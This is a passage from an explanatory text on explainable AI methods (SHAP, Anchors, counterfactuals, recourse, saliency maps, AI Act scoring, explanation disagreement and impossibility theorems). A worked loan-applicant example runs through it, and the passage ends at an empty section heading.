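A share has to be a share of something. SHAP divides the difference between Ana's score and that of a reference case, so the first step is to choose the reference. Take an applicant with all three advantages, who scores 100. Ana scores 30, which leaves a shortfall of 70 to divide. Now turn the reference applicant into Ana one feature at a time, write down how much the score moves at each step, and average over all the possible orders. For feature *i*,

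$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *v(S)* is the score of an applicant with Ana's values for the features in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* change before *i*.

Ana and the reference applicant both have a long credit history, so it gets a share of zero. Only two orders matter.

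| Order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then debt | lose the stable job: 100 → 40, a drop of 60 | lose the low debt: 40 → 30, a drop of 10 |
| Debt, then job | lose the low debt: 100 → 60, a drop of 40 | lose the stable job: 60 → 30, a drop of 30 |

The job's share is (60 + 30) / 2 = 45 and the debt's is (10 + 40) / 2 = 25, which add up to 70. Removing either advantage first also removes the 30-point joint bonus, so averaging over the two orders splits the bonus evenly.

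Lundberg and Lee defend this way of dividing the difference by proving that only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the shares plus the reference score must equal the model's output. Second, a feature that is missing from the case must get a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its share must not fall.

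The equally weighted LIME also gave 45 and 25, because both methods averaged the effect of having a job at low debt and at high debt. The two methods usually disagree when more features interact. Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights that makes a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values, and this became a common way to estimate them. Estimates are necessary because the Shapley formula runs over every subset of features, and a model with forty features has far too many subsets to go through. Faster methods exist for particular types of model, such as collections of decision trees.

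The proof does not choose the reference, and the choice can change the explanation completely.

| Reference | Its score | Job | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with all three advantages | 100 | −45 | −25 | 0 |
| Average of all eight kinds of applicant | 52.5 | −18.75 | −8.75 | +5 |
| Applicant with no advantages | 20 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

All three rows are correct, but from the last one Ana would learn only that her credit history had helped her, which is of no use to her. Lundberg and Lee start from the average prediction, as in the middle row, but this still leaves a choice about how to fill in missing features. Suppose every applicant has a long history, and half of them have both a stable job and low debt while the other half have neither. The average score is 65, so Ana is 35 points below it. One version of SHAP fills in the missing features separately from the ones already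 set. It therefore scores hypothetical applicants with a job and high debt, although the bank has never had any, and attributes 22.5 of the 35 points to the job and 12.5 to the debt. Another version considers only combinations that occur. Knowing that Ana has no job then reveals that she has high debt, so each gets 17.5 points.

The first version describes the model's own arithmetic better, while the second uses realistic applicants but can credit one feature with the effect of another. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe feature attribution as one of the main ways people now deal with complex models, and argue that every version of it relies on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers who publish such numbers also report choices like the reference. A bank could likewise tell Ana, in one sentence, whom it had compared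 her with.

### Anchors

The word "not" makes a film review worse in "not good" and better in "not bad". A list of points for each word can't tell a reader when it helps and when it hurts. This was one reason why LIME's three creators, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, turned from points to rules. An anchor is a rule made of facts about the case, such that the model almost always gives the same answer when those facts hold, whatever the others are. A good anchor has high precision and wide coverage:

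$$\text{precision}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid A\text{ holds for }z\big)\ \ge\ \tau,\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P\big(A\text{ holds for }z\big)$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ, the required precision, at 0.95. Their software begins with a rule that has no conditions, tries adding each of the case's facts in turn, keeps the best one, and continues until the rule is precise enough. For Ana, with all eight kinds of applicant equally likely, it would compare these:

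| Rule | Kinds of applicant covered | Of these, refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| long credit history | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| high debt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| no stable job | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The search ends after one step with the rule "no stable job, so refuse". Ana learns from this rule that paying off her debt would not get her this loan, which neither LIME's points nor SHAP's make clear.

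With many features, the software can't test every case that a rule covers, so it estimates precision from samples. It runs most of its queries on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and stops when the samples show with enough confidence that a rule meets the target. This takes many runs of the model, and researchers are still trying to reduce the computation. *MAnchors* (2025), for example, speeds up the search by reusing rules it has already found.

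An anchor's precision depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If only 4 per cent of the bank's applicants with high debt also had a stable job and a long history, "high debt, so refuse" would reach 96 per cent precision and qualify as an anchor, although the model approves that 4 per cent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with less than perfect precision may reveal nothing about a model if that model can be arbitrarily complex. The software also has to divide numerical features into ranges first, which the Alan Turing Institute warns can create arbitrary thresholds.

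An auditor can still learn a lot from anchors. In a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five earlier offences and a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail. In a model of loans from the website Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For scores between 649 and 699, the prediction also depended on the amount of the loan.

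### Counterfactual explanations

Ana may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how the points divide. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have changed the decision. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. This doesn't require the bank to reveal how its model works or the applicant to understand it.

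To find such a statement, the software searches for a case *x′* that gets the desired score *y′* and is as close as possible to the real case *x*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is the penalty for missing the desired score, and the second is the distance from the real case. The software starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough. In Ana's case, *y′* is 60 and the distance is the number of facts that change.

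| Change | Score | Total at λ = 0.001 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30 | 0.9 | 9 |
| low debt | 40 | 1.4 | 5 |
| stable job | 60 | 1.0 | 1 |
| stable job and low debt | 100 | 3.6 | 18 |

When λ is 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that changing nothing gives the lowest total. At 0.01 or any higher value, having a stable job gives the lowest total. Ana's counterfactual explanation is therefore "If you had had a stable job, you would have scored 60 and we would have approved the loan."

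Low debt alone would have raised Ana's score only to 40, too low for the loan, yet SHAP assigned 25 of the missing points to her debt. Both results are right, because SHAP's 25 is the average of the 40 points that low debt adds for someone with a job and the 10 it adds for someone without one, like Ana. But she might add 25 to her score of 30 and expect 55. If the bank's threshold were 50, she would then pay off her debt, apply again and be surprised by another refusal. A bank that sends people SHAP values should therefore warn them not to use the values to predict how a change would affect their score.

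The distance needs as much care as SHAP's reference case. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the answer for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores and large changes to them look small. Their preferred measure is

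$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature *k* from its middle value in the data. With this measure the same student needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, and the grade average stayed as it was. The measure favours explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to read. It does not work for every kind of feature. If most applicants have a long credit history, the MAD of that feature is zero and the formula divides by zero, which is why Ana's example just counts changes.

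The law school network also gave black students explanations that included being white, which is direct evidence that race affected their predictions. An explanation that omits race does not show that race had no effect, because, as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual mentions only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Ana's does not mention debt, although debt can decide the outcome for other applicants. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may not be the most useful.

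### Recourse

A counterfactual describes a different applicant, and Ana may have no way of becoming that applicant. Recourse means steps that she could take to get a different decision next time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, write the search for them as

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{approve},\quad a\in A(x)$$

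where *a* is a set of changes and *A(x)* contains only the changes that are feasible for that person. Nobody can lower their age. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can go from five credit cards to three but not to half a card. Ustun and colleagues imagine a refusal letter that lists each sufficient change: cut five credit cards to three, or reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

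For linear models, software by Ustun and colleagues finds the easiest set of changes that would get an applicant approved, or proves that none exists, usually in less than a tenth of a second. The proof can matter more than the advice. For example, someone who is too ill to work can score at most 40 on Ana's scorer, so no change they can make would get them approved. Ustun and colleagues think transparency alone does not protect people, because a formula that everyone can read can still permanently exclude some applicants. If the bank approved applicants at 40 points, the same person could qualify by paying off debts.

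Someone has to decide how hard each change suggested by a counterfactual explanation would be. Consider an applicant with a stable job, high debt and a short history, who scores 50. Paying off the debt would raise the score to 90, and waiting until the history counts as long would raise it to 60. Which is easier depends on whether the applicant is in a hurry and whether they have rich parents. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that to choose well between such options, a lender must either guess what is best for the applicant or collect more private information. It could also choose the option that suits its own business. Listing every option would avoid this, but enough of these lists would reveal the model.

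Researchers have since produced many search methods. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 of them in software for comparing them and sorts them into six families. Some treat the search as a logical puzzle, which can guarantee the best answer but becomes slow for large models. Others change the features in small steps towards approval. This is fast but can end at a combination of facts that no real person has. Another family starts from people in the data who got the outcome the applicant wants, which keeps the advice realistic as long as the data contain enough similar people. No single method is best overall for a bank to adopt, because the methods pursue different goals, such as few changes, small changes, or advice that remains valid after the model is updated.

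### Changing the feature or changing the fact

Even feasible advice can fail when Ana tries to follow it. The calculation changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, but real actions tend to change several. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a man who needs a higher income to get credit. He finds a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses him again. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, a smaller increase might have been enough, because his length of employment would have grown.

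Something similar could happen to Ana if she pays off her oldest loan and closes the account, and the bank measures credit history by the oldest open account. She would gain 10 points for low debt but lose 10 for her shorter history, leaving her score at 30. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) therefore argues that recommendations should come from a model of how the features affect one another, rather than from the nearest counterfactual. Building such a model requires knowing those effects. Wachter and colleagues had already conceded that their method ignores them, and defended it partly by arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build. They also noted that it is reasonable to treat features as independent when a person is checking for mistakes in the data. If a clerk has entered Ana's job wrongly, correcting that entry doesn't change her other features.

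A recorded feature can also change while the fact behind it stays the same. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A counterfactual explanation might tell a visitor to get rid of a cough. Cough drops would do that, and the hospital would let in someone who was just as infectious as before. They call getting past the model "acceptance" and changing the underlying fact "improvement". Their method looks for the cheapest action that makes improvement likely enough:

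$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(Y=1\mid do(a),\,x\big)\ge\gamma$$

*Y* = 1 means the person really is healthy, or really will repay, and *do(a)* means the person carries out action *a*. The condition does not include the model's output. For Ana, a real job would count, but a sham contract from a friend's company would not, even though both would change the bank's record from "no" to "yes".

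König and colleagues argue that this protects applicants as well as banks. Suppose a bank's advice does not make people more likely to repay. If the bank promises to approve anyone who follows the advice, it has promised to make bad loans. If it makes no promise, it may retrain its model on the new data, find that the feature applicants changed no longer predicts repayment, and refuse people who did everything it told them. An accurate model would still predict repayment for applicants who had really become more likely to repay. The argument depends on knowing what causes repayment, as causal recourse did. It also assumes that the model predicts something it ought to predict, and König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when it does not.

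One alternative is to change the model so that people gain nothing by gaming it, but this loses some accuracy because features that are easy to fake can be good predictors. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the model and its recommendations together, and reports less incentive for gaming and better predictions. All of this work assumes that the refusal was correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that a person who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs evidence against it rather than a list of things to improve.

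### Heat maps and concepts

A photograph has too many pixels to list the points each one contributes, so explanations of image models are usually heat maps, which colour the regions that contributed most to the output. LIME can produce one by dividing the picture into patches, greying out different combinations of them and fitting its linear stand-in to the results. Other methods use the network's internal calculations. Grad-CAM takes the network's late layers, where each unit still corresponds to a rough position in the picture, and highlights the positions where more activity would raise the score for a label such as "beagle". Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often a black one, changes it gradually into the real one, and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. It gives the same result as SHAP for Ana's formula, 45 for the job and 25 for the debt, when the reference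 is the applicant who has all three advantages. A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matter, so a bright patch on a dog's ear could be due to the ear's shape, colour or texture.

Concept-based methods try to show what a network responded to, in terms that people use. In the best-known one, TCAV, a user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't. The software finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two groups, then checks how often a small push in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". A bank could try the same with a network that reads account statements, using examples of customers in financial distress. The method covers only concepts that someone thought of testing, and it depends on good examples. A related design, the concept bottleneck, makes the network predict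 the concepts first and base its decision on them alone. A loan officer could then see that the network had classed Ana as "in distress" and correct it.

### Which methods fit the AI Act?

A company choosing among these methods will want to know which ones satisfy the law. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to calculate the answer. They read 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 explanation methods, kept the methods that at least ten surveys mentioned, and scored ten.

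Sovrano and colleagues scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups. Faithfulness covers whether the explanation includes only features that mattered, whether it misses any, and how completely it describes the model. Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and how easily someone can manipulate the explanations. Complexity covers how short and how detailed the explanation is. ChatGPT generated the first set of scores, and the researchers then checked them against the research on each method and changed every score.

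A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each part of the AI Act demands. A mandatory property got a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partial requirement 0.5. The score of method *a* under article *r* is the average over the groups that the article requires:

$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{p\in R_r}\frac{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s\,\text{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s}$$

A method receives no credit if it gives the wrong kind of explanation, such as describing the whole model when the article requires an explanation of one decision.

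For example, Anchors was scored against Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision. For robustness, it scored 1 on stability, which is mandatory and has a weight of 1, and 3 on resistance to manipulation, which is a partial requirement and has a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 1.67 out of 5, or 0.33. Anchors also scored 0.70 for faithfulness and 1.00 for brevity, and the average of the three scores is 0.68.

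| Part of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explaining a decision to the person affected | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14: information and oversight for organisations that use the system | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |

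RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of if-then rules that imitate the model. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one feature varies. For Ana's scorer, it would show an average of 30 points without a stable job and 75 with one.

SHAP clearly ranks first under Article 86, but the order of the methods below it is unclear. Applying the same formula to the published scores gives 0.67 to both DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals at once, and CEM, which looks for the smallest set of facts that would keep or change an answer. They tie with RuleSHAP, only 0.01 behind anchors. LIME ranks last of the nine eligible methods, at 0.40, because it has the lowest scores for both faithfulness and robustness.

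Sovrano and colleagues shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the rankings did not change. They did not similarly vary the 1-to-5 scores, although these are judgements and affect the result more. For instance, SHAP's top score for faithfulness applies to exact Shapley values, and the estimates that companies use for large models may deserve a lower one. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove compliance.

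The formula also doesn't measure whether a person can act on the explanation. It ranks SHAP above counterfactuals for Article 86, but Ana would learn from SHAP only that her debt accounted for 25 of her missing points, while a counterfactual would show her that she needs a stable job. Sovrano and colleagues recommend using a faithful method such as SHAP as the main evidence and adding rules or counterfactuals for readers who need something simple. The bank could then keep the Shapley values and their reference case on file for an auditor, and write to Ana that it refuses everyone without a stable job and would have approved her with one.

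## Do the explanations describe the model correctly?

If the bank keeps Shapley values on file, an auditor will want to know whether they describe the model correctly. This is easy to check for Ana's scorer, whose formula fits on one line. Nobody has such a short formula for a large neural network, so researchers either build artificial tests with known answers or prove mathematically what an explanation can reveal.

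### One refusal, several correct explanations

SHAP attributes Ana's result to her job and debt when the reference case is the best possible applicant, but only to her credit history when it is the worst. Both answers are correct, because the first explains why she scored less than the best applicant and the second explains why she scored more than the worst.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference value, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. For instance, zero debt is excellent, but zero income is terrible.

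Comparing Ana with the average applicant makes her explanation depend on other people. If half the bank's applicants have a long credit history, hers gets a share of +5. If nine in ten do, it gets only +1, although neither Ana nor the formula has changed. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes a more extreme case, with models trained on two sets of invented patients that differed only in the rule for one group. For a patient far from that group, SHAP gave one feature a positive share with the first dataset and a negative share with the second.

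More computing power does not remove this dependence. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the reference data as part of what SHAP estimates. Software that samples rows from the training data therefore estimates a different quantity from software that condenses the data into a few typical cases.

The way a bank records a fact can change the explanation of a decision. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted people's ages into bands without changing the model. No more than 5.8 per cent of the predicted classes changed in any test, but in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, SHAP's attributions changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers reran it. In four of six tests, this variation was as large as any effect of the bands on LIME's attribution to age.

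*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as the data resemble those the model learned from. This applies to choosing between two similar samples of applicants, but not to choosing between the average applicant and the ideal one. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the reference as a fault only when researchers leave their reference unstated or present their result as the only correct one. By that standard, both of Ana's explanations are faithful, but she could easily misread either if the bank did not name the reference.

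### Tests with a known answer

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps this way by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrawing the maps. The maps changed for Grad-CAM and for plain gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. But they hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

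In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. An observer could still make out a bird in an Integrated Gradients map after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative pixels no longer matched the original.

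Other researchers have since disputed these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounded the comparison, and reports that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on redesigned tasks. Passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, not that the map is correct.

Another common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. But a picture with holes in it, or an applicant with no recorded income, may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score could fall for that reason alone. Retraining the model without those features avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation and produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. According to Sarpong and Commey, the explanation method that ranks highest on one measure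 of faithfulness often ranks lowest on another.

Researchers who invent their data know in advance which features matter. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created three such tasks, each with 5,000 cases and 20 features, only five or six of which affected the answer. After training a neural network on each task, Katakam compared the attributions with the rule that generated the data. The table gives the results for two of these tasks, one in which features add up and one in which some features multiply each other. A rank correlation of 1 means the explanation ranks the features correctly, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the right one.

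| Method | Adding: rank correlation | Adding: share given to irrelevant features | Multiplying: rank correlation | Multiplying: share given to irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.53 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.43 | 53% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.23 | 63% |

LIME did well when the rule was a sum, as LIME assumes, and badly when features interacted. In the multiplication task, 14 of the 20 features were irrelevant, and LIME assigned them 63 per cent of the total importance. That is only slightly better than the 70 per cent that an explanation weighting all features equally would have given them.

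The top-ranked method, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. A more serious problem is that the benchmark compares explanations with the rule behind the data, while a faithful explanation describes what the network computes. The network had fitted its training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so it may have used some irrelevant features. An explanation that gave those features weight would then be faithful but would score lower on the benchmark. All the methods explained the same network, however, so LIME's much worse performance than the others is still good evidence against using it where features interact strongly.

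### When the methods disagree

Data scientists seldom know the correct explanation of a model's decision, but they can check whether different explanation methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled two explanations that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards refusing a loan or against refusing it.

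Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, from the American program for assessing defendants, COMPAS, had seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more when there were more features. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with the same large patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which work with single pixels, produced practically unrelated rankings.

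Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may be measuring different things, as SHAP did for Ana with two references. But it does mean that "the most important feature" has no single meaning. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86 per cent of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing. A company that wanted to hide an awkward factor could run several methods and send out the result it liked best.

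### Equally good models, different reasons

The bank also chose its model, and it could usually have chosen others that performed equally well overall but disagreed about individual people. This is called model multiplicity. Suppose two scorers each misjudge 20 of every 100 applicants. If they misjudge different people, they disagree about 40 of the 100, and the outcome for those 40 depends on which scorer the bank happened to pick. A later section discusses whether that is a reason to reverse a refusal.

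Models that agree about a person can still give different explanations. Suppose the bank had also tried a scorer that starts at 10 and adds 45 for a stable job, 5 for low debt and 15 for a long history. With the threshold at 60, it approves and refuses exactly the same kinds of applicant as the original. SHAP, with the average of all eight kinds as the reference, explains Ana's refusal like this:

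| Scorer | Job | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −18.75 | −8.75 | +5 |
| Alternative | −22.5 | −2.5 | +7.5 |

Her debt matters more than her history in the original scorer and less in the alternative. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders match. With *n* features and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks. Here the job is first in both, and debt and history swap places, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

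Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made this comparison on 24 datasets from fields including medicine, finance and criminal justice. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained one logistic regression (which gives each feature a fixed weight, much like the alternative scorer) and four models that each combine many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether income is above €30,000. The study then compared the models' SHAP rankings two at a time, using only the cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about two thirds of the total.

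In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In about three quarters of comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the top three features. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main factor was earlier convictions for XGBoost, a tree model, and age for the logistic regression. In census data on income, sex was often among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination might have investigated only the logistic regression.

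Thackshanaramana proposes that interaction between features is the cause. A tree model can learn that a stable job and low debt count for more together than they do separately, as in Ana's scorer. A logistic regression can't, so it spreads the joint bonus over the separate features.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The logistic regressions were slightly less accurate, averaging 79 per cent against 82 to 83 per cent for the tree models. The study also used one version of SHAP for trees and another for the logistic regression, which could itself produce some of the difference. When LIME explained both types on five of the datasets, the gap between 0.68 and 0.42 shrank to 0.08, though LIME's linear approximations also make models look more alike. In a further experiment, pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but they were probably identical because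 XGBoost makes hardly any random choices at its default settings.

Each of these explanations may correctly describe its own model. The EU's highest court requires a company to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and an accurate account of the bank's chosen scorer would meet that requirement. But that account would not show that Ana's debt is what makes her a risk, because another scorer that makes identical decisions puts almost no weight on debt.

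### Opposite models with the same attribution

Tests like these cover particular methods and datasets, but mathematical proofs can cover whole families of methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the model would respond to a change, such as whether a lower debt would raise the score.

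Their main theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference's. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature gets the same share as it would alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the features are continuous, that the model could have any shape made of a few straight pieces, as a neural network can, and that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the person is asking about.

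An invented example with a single feature shows the idea. An applicant owes €10,000, and the reference applicant owes nothing.

| Debt | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| €0 (the reference) | 50 | 50 |
| €5,000 | 40 | 20 |
| €8,000 | 34 | 26 |
| €10,000 (the applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| €12,000 | 26 | 34 |

In both models, the debt's share is 30 − 50 = −20. But paying off €2,000 would raise the applicant's score by 4 points in model A and lower it by 4 in model B. The general proof works the same way. However the model behaves near the applicant, we can change its behaviour further away, where the reference data are, to make the share any number we like. Any attribution is therefore compatible with any local behaviour.

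Now suppose someone uses the attributions to test whether a model has some property, such as a score that rises with debt. Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting the property when it is there, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that it isn't, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on these attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

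That result describes the worst case, and a real bank might never build model B. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tables of data and three collections of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to the feature mattered much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no better on the images.

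This is compatible with Katakam's benchmark, where SHAP beat LIME whenever the rule was not a simple sum. Katakam asked which features mattered most, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if one of them changed slightly. LIME suits the second question because it uses only cases near the person. People do confuse the two questions. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers studying clinical trials who took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule about who could take part had no effect on the survival results. Ana's debt has a Shapley value of exactly zero when the reference is an applicant with no advantages, but lowering the debt would add 10 points to her score.

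### Advice that has to jump

People might reasonably expect an explanation to point them towards a change that would help, and expect people in similar positions to get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no method can meet both expectations.

Their running example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card, during which the system kept rejecting the photo. Suppose a program accepts a portrait only if the face and the background differ enough in brightness. Let *x* be how much lighter the background is than the face (negative if it is darker), and let the program's score be *x*². Suppose also that people need to raise their score by at least 1 point and can change *x* by at most 2.

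Only a lighter background gains enough if *x* is above 0.75, and only a darker one does if *x* is below −0.75. Either works in between. We can write the advice as a number, positive for "lighter" and negative for "darker". The number has to be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so if it changes smoothly, it must pass through zero somewhere in between. Zero means "change nothing", which is wrong for someone who needs a change and could make one, so the advice has to jump at some point.

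The theorem needs few assumptions. How much a person benefits must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and people must have enough room to change their inputs. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models that companies use, including neural networks and decision trees, because it arises wherever people with similar inputs have to change them in opposite directions. They would rather give up smoothness than useful advice, so two people with nearly identical photos could receive opposite instructions, both correct. Sovrano and colleagues marked methods down for giving similar cases different explanations, but for a model like this, a perfectly stable method would have to leave at least one person without useful advice.

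### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* starts from the minimal requirement that an explanation should reveal something about the model's other outputs that the output the person received did not.

If Ana knew nothing about the scorer, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible tables of decisions, because each of the eight kinds of applicant could be approved or refused. Her own refusal leaves 128 of them. The counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with a stable job fixes one more row and leaves 64. The anchor "no stable job, so refuse" fixes three rows besides her own, so it alone reduces the 128 to 16.

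The formal definition extends this kind of counting to models with endlessly many possible inputs. Let $F_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models that Ana considers possible and that give her the output she got. Let $F_{\text{explain}}$ be those among them that would also give her the same explanation. Then draw a random sample *S* of other applicants. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

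$$P\big(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where the bar means that only the outputs for the sample count. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of outputs for those applicants that was possible before.

SHAP fails this requirement if the features are continuous and Ana knows only that the model is a decision tree of some unknown depth. Her exact SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one feature value with her, such as the same income to the cent. A deep enough tree can put every applicant in the sample into a separate tiny box of feature values that includes none of Ana's. Someone could then change those applicants' scores at will and adjust the tree elsewhere to keep Ana's SHAP values the same, so she learns nothing about the other applicants' scores from her explanation.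 Explaining a thousand applicants' scores would not help, because the same construction works for any finite number of explanations.

A tree that applies at most *K* tests before it decides has at most $2^K$ boxes. If Ana knows this limit, a large enough sample makes the explanation informative, because the sample uses every box and leaves none for setting the SHAP values afterwards. Gradients are likewise informative only if the reader knows that they can't change too abruptly from one case to the next.

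Two kinds of explanation remain informative for trees of any depth. One is an anchor with 100 per cent precision, because everyone it covers gets the same decision. The other is a counterfactual proven to be the nearest one, because everyone closer to Ana than that counterfactual must get the same decision as she did. In practice, software usually finds a nearby counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

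The definition counts only what a reader can know for certain, which is a strict standard. Someone who believes that banks rarely use models full of tiny boxes could still draw probable conclusions from SHAP, but the researchers leave such reasoning to future work. They accept that explanations can still help a developer looking for errors, who can tolerate an occasional false lead. They are concerned with legal and safety-critical uses, where people need reliable conclusions.

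### Ways around the theorems

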